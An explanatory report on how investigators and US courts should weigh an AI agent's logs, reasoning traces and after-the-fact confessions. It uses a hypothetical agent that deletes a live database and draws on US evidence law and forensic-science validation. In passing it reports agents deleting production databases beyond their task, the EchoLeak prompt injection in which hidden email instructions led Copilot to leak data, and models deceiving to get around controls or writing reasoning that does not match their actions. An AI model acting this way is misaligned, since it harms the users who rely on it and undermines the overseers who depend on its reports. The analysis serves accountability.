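# Admissibility and weight of AI agent records in incident investigations

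## What is an investigator deciding when an AI agent's records come in?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human supervision. It is built around a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Other software gives the model a task and some information, carries out the step the model picks, and returns the result so the model can pick the next step. An instruction the agent uses to act on other software is called a tool call. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, analyzed one agent, the open-source assistant OpenClaw, which can send emails, control a web browser and run commands on its owner's computer.

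AI agents can cause harm because they take actions. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), an incident occurs when the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that definitions differ on whether near misses count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses.

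Different investigators want to know different things. The company that built or ran the agent holds most of the records and mainly wants to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* came from such an inquiry, after OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company in July 2026. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated the same events from outside. A regulator asks whether someone broke a rule. An accident board, like those that examine plane crashes, looks for causes and recommends changes. A court decides who is responsible, and a jury or judge settles the facts. Lawyers call whoever decides what happened the fact-finder, and this report uses the term for all of these bodies.

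Whether an incident must be reported can depend on whether the model acted deceptively, which a server log does not record. Sidhu and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain cases in which a model used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls.

### A deleted database

The rest of this report uses an invented case. A company that rents out camping gear tells its AI agent to clean up a test database and touch nothing else. A few minutes later, the live customer database is gone. The investigator receives five items.

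| Item | Who produced it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's log | The provider's servers | A request at 14:07 to delete the live database, made with the agent's access key |
| Agent's own log | The software that runs the agent | The delete command and the provider's reply |
| Reasoning trace | The model, during the task | "This looks like an old test copy, safe to remove" |
| Later statement | The model, that evening, when an engineer asked | "I knew I was not allowed to do that" |
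| Summary | A different AI, working from the other four | "The agent knowingly broke its instructions" |

An activity log records an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself while working. A transcript is the full sequence of one run, including its actions and any reasoning that survives. A self-report is anything a model says about its own conduct or motives, whether in its reasoning or under questioning afterwards. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's session transcripts hold conversation, reasoning and tool calls together, so an investigator who accepts or rejects "the transcript" is ruling on several kinds of evidence at once.

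According to the trace, the agent mistook one database for another, but according to the later statement, it broke a rule it knew about. The summary repeats the statement and omits the trace without explaining why.

A similar incident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the firm's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The model later generated a confession that it had guessed and skipped verification, according to Jacobs in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The OECD's summary of the incident, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task and is labelled "AI generated". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that, as part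 of the remedy, the cloud provider recovered the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions, which helps whatever information the model had.

### What investigators look for

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for finding causes of this kind. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace a crash from the pilot's error back to the supervision and organisation behind it.

The causes closest to the harm are what they call cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooked something, misunderstood it, chose badly or carried out its choice badly. The term covers flaws that an observer can see in the agent's output or behaviour, and it doesn't assume a humanlike mind. System factors underlie these errors and stay the same from job to job. These are training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding (the code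 that connects the model to its users and tools). Contextual factors are specific to the job and include the wording of the task, the tools available, and the information the agent had or lacked.

Several of these may hold at once for the deleted database. Perhaps the scaffolding didn't require a person to confirm deletions, the access key opened the live database when the job needed only the test one, and the agent mistook the live database for the test one. An investigator who stops at the agent's mistake has found something to blame but learned little about how to prevent another deletion.

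Investigators need records to test each suspected cause. Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs from every component, with timestamps and identifiers, so that an investigator can see what each part received and passed on. They ask for system documentation: the exact model version, a log of recent changes and, in serious cases, enough access to run the same system again. They also ask for information about the tools, including the permissions each one required and its state before, during and after the agent used it. Under their proposal, incident reports would include redacted logs, and developers would keep the complete logs for investigators who request them.

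Others would add to the list. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) emphasises the agent's context, meaning everything the model could read at each step, even more than its reasoning. METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For now, the records available to investigators depend largely on what companies choose to keep. The EU's duties to log events in high-risk systems and retain the logs will not begin until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026).

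Ezell and colleagues list which records help identify which causes. In their list, the reasoning trace helps with every category of cause, while the user's prompt helps only with contextual factors. They discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. From public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or had identified them and complied anyway. The same question arises in the database case, and they look to the reasoning trace to answer it. Yet they also warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced its actions, so the record most useful for telling a mistake from a knowing breach may be unreliable. Their list does not include answers that a model gives after the incident.

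### Coming in and counting

The framework is a guide to gathering evidence. Under the law of evidence, what an investigator may then do with that evidence depends on its admissibility and weight. Admissibility is whether the fact-finder may use an item as evidence at all. Weight is how much an admitted item should affect the conclusion. An admitted item can have no weight. *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, a law course handout, gives the example of a jury that hears an eyewitness but gives the testimony zero weight because it believes the witness is lying. A threshold test, or gate, is a condition that an item must meet before it may support a finding. An investigator can still read an item that fails and use it to find better evidence, but cannot rest a conclusion on it.

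An investigator can put a number on weight using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, the blood at a crime scene is type A, as is the blood of the accused and of half the suspect population. A match is certain if the accused is guilty and has a probability of 0.5 if not, so the ratio is 2:1. On this account, evidence with a ratio of 1:1 is irrelevant. Some scholars reject the account because courts admit facts that fit both sides' stories equally well.

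The same calculation can be applied to the sentence "I knew I was not allowed to do that". Suppose, with made-up figures, that when an annoyed engineer confronts them, agents that had registered a prohibition produce this sentence 90 times in 100, and agents that had not produce it 45 times in 100. The ratio is 2:1, as with the blood. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so an investigator who began at even odds would move to 2:1, or about 67%. That would be enough for a civil court that applies the preponderance standard, under which a fact need only be more likely than not. But if agents with no such knowledge also produce the sentence 90 times in 100, the ratio is 1:1 and the investigator's odds should not change. The sentence's value as evidence depends on how the two rates compare, which an investigator cannot learn by reading the sentence more closely.

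Authenticity is a separate question. A record is authentic if it is what someone claims it is, whether or not its content is true. The chat service's files might prove that this model produced this sentence at 18:32, and the sentence could still be false. Zhao (2026) describes a similar problem with logs in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. In this hypothetical case, an agent emails a document to a press address after its chat window logs a confirmation under a user's account. The email was sent and the confirmation is in the log, but the entry establishes only that the interface recorded a confirmation, not what the user understood or intended. The company's authorisation server holds no permission that covers the email. Zhao also notes that signatures can protect a record's integrity but not its completeness, because they cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded.

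The five items also differ in how they connect to the deletion. The provider's entry is a trace of conduct, a by-product of the request itself. The agent's log is also a trace, though software on the agent's own side wrote it. "I knew I was not allowed to do that" is an assertion about conduct, made afterwards, and its value depends on whether anything links it to what happened during the run. The other AI's summary is an opinion. It adds no observations to the other four records, so it can be no better than they are and may be worse. The reasoning trace is hard to classify. The model wrote it during the run, so it is part of the conduct, but "this looks like an old test copy" is also an assertion, and the model may have been responding to something else.

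This is why the same words can be good evidence for one finding and poor evidence for another. Similarly, the rule against hearsay generally stops a witness from repeating an absent person's statement in court as proof that it was true. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, applies this idea to language models by treating a model's report as data and the report's content as a hypothesis. The later statement is excellent evidence that the model produces confessions when an engineer asks, but that does not make it evidence of knowledge at 14:07. An investigator must therefore always judge an item of evidence in relation to a particular finding. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) limits such findings to yes-or-no questions about particular events, the authority behind them and the relations between them. The provider's log bears directly on one such question, "Did a request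 with the agent's key delete the live database?", while "Did the agent know?" is harder even to state in those terms.

### Two answers

One answer is to admit everything relevant and let doubts about reliability lower its weight. In his classic 1898 statement of this view, the legal scholar James Bradley Thayer excluded everything irrelevant and, with many exceptions, admitted the rest. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, relevant evidence need only tend to make a fact more or less probable. On this view, even a shaky record carries some information, so excluding it can only leave the fact-finder knowing less. Records can also support each other. The agent's log may be weak alone but persuasive once it matches the provider's log to the second, and an investigator who had excluded it would never discover the match. Tests of reliability take time, agents change quickly, and a company with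 its customer data missing cannot wait for a validation study. An investigator who distrusts the confession can say so, give it little or no weight, and leave it in the file where others can check the judgement.

The other answer is to make a record pass a reliability test before it may support a finding. Discounting works only if the fact-finder knows roughly how much to discount, and for an untested record that is a guess. People may also discount too little, because a fluent first-person confession reads like eyewitness testimony. US courts have required a similar test for expert evidence since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*. Šekrst argues for such a test for models' reports about their inner states. In her view, a statement that training installed, and that nobody has shown to depend on the state it describes, misleads the reader and should be excluded. Her experiments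 used small models and concerned claims about consciousness, so applying her argument to an agent's confession about a deleted database requires further support. Supporters of a threshold would reply that whoever wants to rely on the confession should have to show that it is reliable.

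## How does the legal test for reliability work, and why did judges pass it to juries?

Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, judges in US federal courts admit most relevant evidence and leave its weight to the jury, but expert opinions must also pass a reliability test. A judge first considers whether the evidence is relevant, then whether it is authentic and, if it is an expert's opinion, whether it is reliable. The standard of proof differs between steps. For more than twenty years, many judges applied a lenient standard where the rules called for a strict one, so questions about reliability went to juries.

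These rules do not bind a company's own inquiry or an accident board, but they are a useful guide because judges have decades of experience separating doubts that keep evidence out from doubts that only weaken it.

### Relevance and authenticity

Relevance is the easiest requirement to meet. Under Rule 401 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable and that fact matters to the case. Rule 402 makes relevant evidence admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it.

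One of those other rules, Rule 403, allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweigh its value as proof. A judge could exclude the agent's later statement, "I knew I was not allowed to do that", if its true ratio were 2:1 and jurors were likely to treat it like a signed confession. But because the dangers must "substantially" outweigh the value, close calls favour admission. The judge could instead admit the statement only as evidence that the model produces confessions. If a party then asks, Rule 105 requires the judge to instruct the jury to use it for nothing else.

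Next, the party offering an item (the proponent) must authenticate it. Rule 901(a) requires enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the proponent claims. The judge does not have to be convinced. Jesse Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, describes this as a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). According to the minutes of the committee's May 2026 meeting, if one side credibly claims that AI fabricated a video, the other side can answer with a witness who recognises the people in it, and the video can go to the jury.

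A proponent can authenticate machine output under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process or system that made the record and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person do this in a written certificate instead of coming to court. Under both rules the judge applies the usual authenticity standard, even though "accurate result" sounds like a reliability test, and need only find that a jury could accept the showing. Furman points out that the other side can still object that the certified information is unreliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had already concluded, in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), that machine learning raises a problem of reliability and not of authenticity.

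Reliability gets its own test in Rule 702, which covers expert witnesses. According to the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2023), the proponent must show the court that, more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the fact-finder;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

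Suppose an engineer testifies that the agent deleted the camping company's database. Under (b), the judge would ask which logs the engineer examined. Under (c), the judge would ask whether matching a request to an agent by its access key is a sound method. Under (d), the judge would ask whether the engineer did the matching properly and drew only the conclusions it supports.

All this assumes that an engineer testifies. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert to explain it. A proposed Rule 707 would cover such cases, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving closer to shelving the judiciary's AI rules.

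### Who decides, and how sure they must be

Rule 104 divides these questions between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether evidence is admissible. The Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the judge must personally find it more likely than not that the proponent has met the requirement.

Rule 104(b) covers evidence whose relevance depends on some further fact. The proponent needs only enough proof to support a finding that the fact exists. Under *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the judge considers whether a jury could reasonably find the fact more likely than not. Rule 104(a) uses the same level of probability, but requires the judge to be personally persuaded.

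Whether Rule 104(a) or Rule 104(b) applies can decide whether evidence is admitted. The camping company wants to use its instruction to "touch nothing else" as evidence that the agent knew the live database was off limits. The instruction is relevant to what the agent knew only if it reached the model. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that it did, but accepts that a sensible juror could put the chance at 60%. Under Rule 104(b), the judge admits the instruction and the jury decides whether it reached the model. If Rule 104(a) governed the question, the judge would exclude the instruction because he or she thinks it probably didn't reach the model.

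Daniel Capra, a law professor who serves as the committee's reporter and drafts its proposals, explained this split at the May 2026 meeting. He said judges are no better than juries at deciding what is relevant, but are better at deciding other questions of admissibility, such as whether an expert is reliable. Letting a jury decide a question like the camping company's is also less risky, because jurors who conclude that the instruction never reached the model will probably ignore it, while jurors who hear an unreliable expert may believe the expert.

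In 2026 the committee proposed to rewrite both halves of Rule 104. The proposal would add the preponderance standard to Rule 104(a), which has never contained it, so lawyers have to know *Bourjaily* to find it. It would also remove the idea of "conditional relevance" from Rule 104(b). Ronald Allen, a law professor whom the committee invited to speak, argued that all relevance is conditional. In one of his examples, a prisoner claims self-defence after a fight with guards and wants to show that they were putting on leather gloves as they came to his cell. Everybody in the town where the prison is the main employer knows that gloves mean a fight, but jurors in Chicago would need a witness to explain that. The gloves prove the same thing in both places, and only the source of the jurors' background knowledge differs.

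The new Rule 104(b) would apply one lenient standard to all questions of relevance. Evidence would meet it if the fact-finder could reasonably find that the evidence satisfies Rule 401. The committee had to change Rules 104(a) and 104(b) together, because if it had added the preponderance standard to Rule 104(a) alone, lawyers could have argued that ordinary relevance had to meet that standard too.

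One member said the Rule 104(b) change addressed no existing problem, but the committee voted for the package without opposition. Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, "Conditional Relevance," May Not Be Dead*, expects conditional relevance to disappear soon. The public has until February 2027 to comment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* (2026). Under the proposal, the judge would still decide an expert's reliability by a preponderance of the evidence.

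### Daubert, Joiner and Kumho

Before 1993, many federal courts followed *Frye*, a 1923 decision about an early lie detector, and admitted a scientific technique only if its field generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, two children with serious birth defects and their parents sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of published human studies. The lower courts rejected this evidence because it lacked general acceptance. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye*, and it made trial judges responsible for keeping out unreliable scientific testimony.

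The Court suggested what a judge might consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, or has tested it;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards control how experts carry it out;
- whether the scientific community generally accepts it.

An expert does not have to satisfy every factor, and judges may consider others. The error rate is the factor closest to the likelihood ratio. A researcher could replace the invented rates of 90 and 45 in 100 with measured ones by putting the angry engineer's question to hundreds of agents, some with a prohibition and some without.

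The families lost again when the case went back to the Ninth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts. Its judges gave weight to whether experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit or had formed their opinions in order to testify. These experts had offered their qualifications, their conclusions and "their assurances of reliability", and the judges thought this was not enough.

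In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, toxic chemicals in the equipment he repaired. His experts cited studies in which infant mice developed tumours after huge doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts because a court may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". In *Daubert*, the Court had told judges to examine an expert's methods, not the conclusions. It now accepted that methods and conclusions are not entirely distinct, since a strange conclusion can be a sign that someone misused a good method.

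*Joiner* also held that appeals courts may overturn a trial judge's ruling on expert testimony only for an abuse of discretion. The same standard applies whether the judge admitted or excluded the testimony, so an appeals court can uphold opposite rulings by two trial judges on similar experts.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty from scientists to all experts. The expert in that case had examined a burst tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect. The Court allowed judges to adapt the *Daubert* factors to the kind of expertise. It also warned that general acceptance within a field does not show reliability when the field itself is unreliable, as with astrology or necromancy. An engineer who interprets server logs falls under *Kumho*. Long experience can qualify such a witness, but according to the committee's notes in the U.S. Code, the witness must explain how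 that experience leads to the conclusion.

The committee wrote the requirements of sufficient data, reliable methods and reliable application into Rule 702 in 2000. Its note, following an earlier appeals court decision, explains that the proponent must show that an opinion is reliable but need not show that it is correct. Two experts who use different accepted methods and disagree can therefore both testify.

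### How the threshold turned into weight

One sentence in *Daubert* did a lot to weaken the test. The Court wrote that cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions are the "traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence". Read literally, this applies only to evidence that has already passed the test. But many judges quoted it while deciding whether evidence should pass, and so treated the availability of cross-examination as a reason to admit the evidence.

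The Court had not made its meaning clear. Capra (2024) observes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that *Daubert* has language for everyone. Lenient judges could cite the "shaky but admissible" line and a remark about the "liberal thrust" of the Federal Rules. Strict judges could cite the preponderance standard, but it appeared only in a short passage of a very long committee note and in a footnote to *Daubert*, not in Rule 702 itself. The footnote relied on *Bourjaily*, which interpreted Rule 104(a), but the text of that rule contained no standard of proof.

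Judges also kept quoting an older case, *Loudermill v. Dow Chemical* (1988), after a sufficient factual basis became a condition of admitting expert opinion in 2000. In that case, decided five years before *Daubert*, the Eighth Circuit wrote that the factual basis of an expert's opinion generally goes to its credibility and not its admissibility. A judge had to exclude the opinion only if it was so fundamentally unsupported that it could not help the jury.

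RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702*, a law firm's commentary, gives *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* as an example of the drift. The expert in that patent case had run a computer simulation, and the other side attacked the inputs. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, refused to exclude the testimony. A simulation with the wrong inputs will give a wrong answer however good the software is. So although cross-examination can expose bad inputs, it is hard to see how a judge could find that the opinion rests on sufficient data without looking at the inputs.

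Rule 702 requires the proponent to show that the expert had enough data. When a judge treats doubts about the data as a matter of weight, the burden shifts to the opponent, who has to persuade the jury that the data were insufficient. The opponent usually does this by cross-examining a confident specialist who knows far more about the subject than anyone else in the room.

The best-known count of how often this happened comes from Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporations and defence lawyers, whose members benefit when judges exclude plaintiffs' experts. It reviewed 1,059 federal trial court opinions on expert testimony from 2020 and reported that 65% did not mention the preponderance standard. That figure measures only what judges wrote, and a judge can apply a standard without naming it. Capra similarly points out that a judge who called a defect a matter of weight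 may already have found, by a preponderance, that the expert had a sufficient basis.

So we can't tell from the count how many experts judges should have excluded. There is better evidence that judges were misapplying the rule, because the rulemaking committee examined the問題 itself. In 2015 David Bernstein, a law professor, and Eric Lasker, a defence lawyer, published an article collecting rulings that left these questions to juries. The committee took up the issue, and its 2023 note says that "many courts" have held that the sufficiency of an expert's basis and the application of the expert's method are questions of weight rather than admissibility. The note calls those rulings "an incorrect application of Rules 702 and 104(a)".

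### The 2023 amendment

The amendment took effect on 1 December 2023 and made two changes to Rule 702. It moved the preponderance standard into the rule's text, and the proponent must now demonstrate "to the court" that each requirement is more likely than not satisfied. It also changed part (d), which used to require that the expert had reliably applied the methods and now requires that the expert's opinion reflect a reliable application of them. A judge should therefore compare the conclusion with the method and exclude an opinion that goes further than the method supports.

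Capra had drafted a blunter rule, a separate ban on overstatement, because critics of forensic science had persuaded him that experts routinely claim more than their methods support. The Department of Justice, whose prosecutors rely on forensic experts, opposed it. Other committee members worried that lawyers would argue over wording, for example whether an expert overstates by testifying that a driver "definitely" caused a crash. The new wording of part (d) was the compromise.

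The committee's note explains which doubts about expert testimony are now for the judge and which are for the jury. The judge must decide whether an expert has a sufficient basis for an opinion. If so, the expert's not having read every existing study goes to weight, which the jury decides. More generally, once the judge has found that an opinion meets a requirement, further attacks on that point are for the jury. The note also advises judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible, and forensic experts to avoid claiming complete certainty if their method is subjective.

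In its note, the committee does not require perfection and warns against nitpicking. A judge also does not have to make a finding of reliability if nobody objects to the expert. The opposing party in a lawsuit has good reason to object, but when a company investigates its own agent, there may be no opposing party.

### What courts did next

Some appeals courts had begun to apply the reliability test more strictly before the 2023 amendment took effect. In *Sardis v. Overhead Door* (2021), a case about a death, the Fourth Circuit reversed a verdict for the plaintiff because the trial judge had "improperly abdicated" the gatekeeping role. *The Standards for Admission of Expert Testimony*, from the law-firm network ALFA International, treats the case as an early application of the amended rule because the judges had taken the committee's work into account.

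The Federal Circuit followed in 2025 with *EcoFactor v. Google*, which all its participating judges heard together, a procedure courts reserve for important questions. EcoFactor had won about $20 million from Google in a patent dispute over smart thermostats. Its damages expert had told the jury that three licences, which other companies had bought for lump sums, showed that those companies had agreed to a particular royalty for each device. The majority read the licences and found that they did not support this claim. The expert's opinion therefore lacked sufficient facts and the trial judge should have excluded it, so Google got a new trial on damages.

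The decision shows that the line can be hard to draw. The committee wrote in 2000 that a judge may not exclude an expert merely because the judge believes one side's version of disputed facts. In *EcoFactor*, the majority thought there was no factual dispute because the contracts could not support the expert's reading. Judge Leonard Stark, who dissented in part, would have left the disagreement to the jury. The same court had left disputed simulation inputs to a jury in *Liquid Dynamics*.

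In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), the Ninth Circuit reviewed the exclusion of an expert who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for a man's blood cancer. The expert had listed possible causes and ruled out the others. The judges upheld the exclusion because the expert had no reliable basis for ruling out obesity. They also said that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favour of admission, although some readers had found one in the court's earlier decisions.

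Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. IADC, an association of defence lawyers, claims that the amendment "definitively overruled" specific influential opinions. Capra's account does not go that far. In it, defence lawyers asked the committee to name the offending cases in its note, and the committee refused because it did not want to attack individual judges and lacked the information to review each decision. A lower court may therefore still find one of the old opinions in its own circuit and be unsure whether that opinion is binding. *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony*, from the plaintiffs' firm DiCello Levitt, describes the situation eighteen months after the amendment as murky, with courts and lawyers divided over whether the rule had changed substantially.

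By 2026 the committee had evidence that some courts were making much the same error outside Rule 702 as the one it had tried to correct for expert testimony. Furman reports that these courts had mistaken admissibility requirements for "conditions" of relevance and applied Rule 104(b)'s lenient standard to them. This error is one reason for the proposal to rewrite Rule 104.

*EcoFactor* and *Engilis* are good evidence that at least two appeals courts now take the threshold seriously, but weaker evidence about everyday practice, because trial judges make most rulings on experts and appeals courts still review those rulings with deference.

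### The case for leaving it to the jury

The proposed amendment drew more than 500 public comments, according to Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*, and plaintiffs' lawyers severely criticised the standard as too high.

Their main objection, as DiCello Levitt reports it, is that the amendment gives judges a licence to usurp the jury's role. The Constitution guarantees a jury in most federal civil cases for damages, and deciding which expert to believe is a large part of a juror's job. The danger is real where it is hard to separate whether an expert has enough facts from whether those facts are true, as in *EcoFactor*. The reply is that reliability is a lower standard than correctness. A judge who keeps to it will often admit an expert the judge would not believe.

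Plaintiffs also tend to lose more than defendants when a judge excludes their expert. A person who claims that a chemical caused a cancer usually cannot prove it without an expert. If the judge excludes the expert, the case ends before a jury hears it, as happened in *Joiner* and *Engilis*. A defendant whose expert is excluded can still argue that the plaintiff has not proved the claim. Rule 702 applies equally to both sides, but a mistaken exclusion tends to hurt the side with the burden of proof. In criminal cases the prosecution has that burden, so the same threshold protects defendants.

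A third objection is that judges are not scientists. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part in *Daubert*, feared that the decision would require judges to become amateur scientists, and said he did not understand what the majority meant by falsifiability. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), a survey of 400 state trial judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, found that only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability or of error rates, though most supported the gatekeeping role.

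This is a serious problem for the threshold, but it does not mean that juries should decide instead. Jurors have no more scientific training than judges, and the committee defended gatekeeping on the ground that jurors have difficulty evaluating an expert's methods. Judges also have some advantages over jurors. A judge can read written arguments from both sides, hold a separate hearing and order an expert to explain the reasoning in writing. Judges see similar experts repeatedly, and they can give reasons that an appeals court can check, whereas a jury usually gives only a verdict. These advantages do not make a judge good at statistics, but they give the parties a chance to find the error.

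The threshold was never meant to exclude all weak evidence. When the committee reviewed the case law in 2000, it found that exclusion was the exception, and it quoted the "shaky but admissible" line with approval. Cross-examination works reasonably well against an expert who skipped a study or made an arithmetic error. It helps much less when nobody knows a method's error rate, because the opposing lawyer has no figure to put to the witness.

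### Sorting the doubts about the provider's log

Suppose the camping company sues the firm that sold it the agent. The company offers the cloud provider's log, which records a deletion request at 14:07, and an engineer's testimony that the agent sent the request. The rules sort the possible doubts about this evidence as follows.

| Doubt | Rule | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the entry bear on who deleted the database? | 401 | The judge, who considers whether a jury could reasonably find that it does |
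| Is this really the provider's log? | 901(a) | The jury, once there is enough evidence to support a yes |
| Did the engineer examine enough records? | 702(b) | The judge, by a preponderance |
| Is matching requests by access key a reliable method? | 702(c) | The judge, by a preponderance |
| Did the engineer apply the method properly and stay within what it supports? | 702(d) | The judge, by a preponderance |
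| Should the engineer have checked one more backup log? | None, if the basis was sufficient | The jury, as a matter of weight |

The possibility that somebody else used the agent's key could affect either the admissibility of an expert's testimony or its weight. The committee's notes in the U.S. Code contrast two appeals court decisions on this kind of doubt. In *Claar v. Burlington*, the court excluded the testimony of experts who had failed to consider other obvious causes. In *Ambrosini v. Labarraque*, the court held that some remaining possible causes affect only the testimony's weight, provided the expert has considered the most obvious ones and reasonably ruled them out. By the same reasoning, a judge should exclude the testimony of an engineer who never asked who else held the key. If the engineer checked the list of key holders, found no sign of other use and still could not rule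 out a theft, the jury should weigh the remaining doubt.

Part (d) also limits how the engineer may state the conclusion. The provider's log and the agent's own log together may support the statement that the agent sent the request. If the engineer also says that the agent knew the database was live, the judge should exclude that part of the opinion.

The company might offer the log without the engineer, using a certificate under Rule 902(13). The entry for 14:07 records an event and is not obviously an opinion, so Rule 702 would probably not apply. If the seller suspected that the provider's software had dropped entries or that its clock was wrong, it could still object under Rule 901(b)(9), but the company would need only enough evidence for a jury to find that the system produces accurate results. The jury could therefore see the log without a judge first applying Rule 702's strict test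 to the software that wrote it, even though the engineer's reading of the log would have had to pass that test.

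## What did forensic science show about admitting methods before testing them?

For most of the twentieth century, US courts let examiners testify that a hair, bullet or fingerprint came from a particular person or gun, although hardly anyone had measured how often the examiners were wrong. When researchers did measure it, they found that some methods worked fairly well and others barely worked at all, though courts had admitted both on much the same grounds.

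These are feature-comparison methods, in which an examiner compares a sample from a crime scene with one from a suspect and judges whether they have the same source. According to PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), DNA testing was the first thing to make people question these methods seriously. PCAST, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, was a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House.

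Early DNA laboratories had no consistent rules for declaring a match, and in 1989 a New York court excluded DNA evidence for that reason. Scientists then developed reliable procedures. Lawyers used the improved tests to reopen old convictions, and by 2016 DNA had cleared 342 people. In many of their trials, forensic experts had wrongly told the jury that hair, bullets or bitemarks pointed to the defendant.

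### What the two reports found

In 2009 the US National Research Council published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a report requested by Congress. The council concluded that much forensic evidence entered criminal trials "without any meaningful scientific validation". It blamed this less on a few bad analysts than on uneven training, missing standards and a shortage of research.

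In 2015, President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) whether scientists should do more to ensure that forensic evidence is reliable. The council reviewed over 2,000 papers and divided the question of reliability into two parts.

A method has foundational validity if empirical studies show it to be "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate", at levels that researchers have measured and that suit the intended use. A method is repeatable if the same examiner gives the same answer twice, and reproducible if different examiners agree. PCAST wanted such studies from more than one group.

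For a method to be valid as applied, the examiner must have shown in tests that they can use it reliably, must have done so in the case at hand, and must claim no more than the studies support. PCAST meant foundational validity and validity as applied to correspond to parts (c) and (d) of Rule 702, respectively.

An examiner can carry out an invalid method perfectly, just as an astrologer can cast a horoscope without an arithmetic mistake. Care in an individual case therefore cannot make up for the method's lack of foundational validity.

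How researchers test a method depends on how much judgement it involves. Each step in ordinary DNA analysis follows a fixed procedure, so researchers can check the steps one by one. A firearms examiner decides by eye, so researchers have to treat the examiner as a black box. In a black-box study, many examiners compare samples whose true source the researchers know, and the researchers count the mistakes.

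| Method | PCAST's conclusion in 2016 |
|---|---|
| DNA from one or two people | Valid |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Not valid when it rests on an examiner's judgement; some software is valid within limits |
| Fingerprints | Valid, with more errors than jurors probably expect |
| Firearms | Not yet shown to be valid, because only one suitable study existed |
| Matching a print to one particular shoe | No suitable studies |
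| Bitemarks | Far from valid, with poor prospects of improvement |
| Hair under a microscope | The studies that the Justice Department cited did not establish validity |

The bitemark results were especially poor. Before comparing an injury with anyone's teeth, examiners have to decide whether there is enough evidence to say if it is a human bitemark. In one study, 38 certified examiners considered that question for photographs of 100 injuries and agreed unanimously on only four.

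### Why experience is no substitute

A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the FBI had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. As PCAST points out, this assumes that every mistake came to light. In real cases, usually nobody knows the right answer, so an examiner can make 10,000 comparisons without learning how many were correct.

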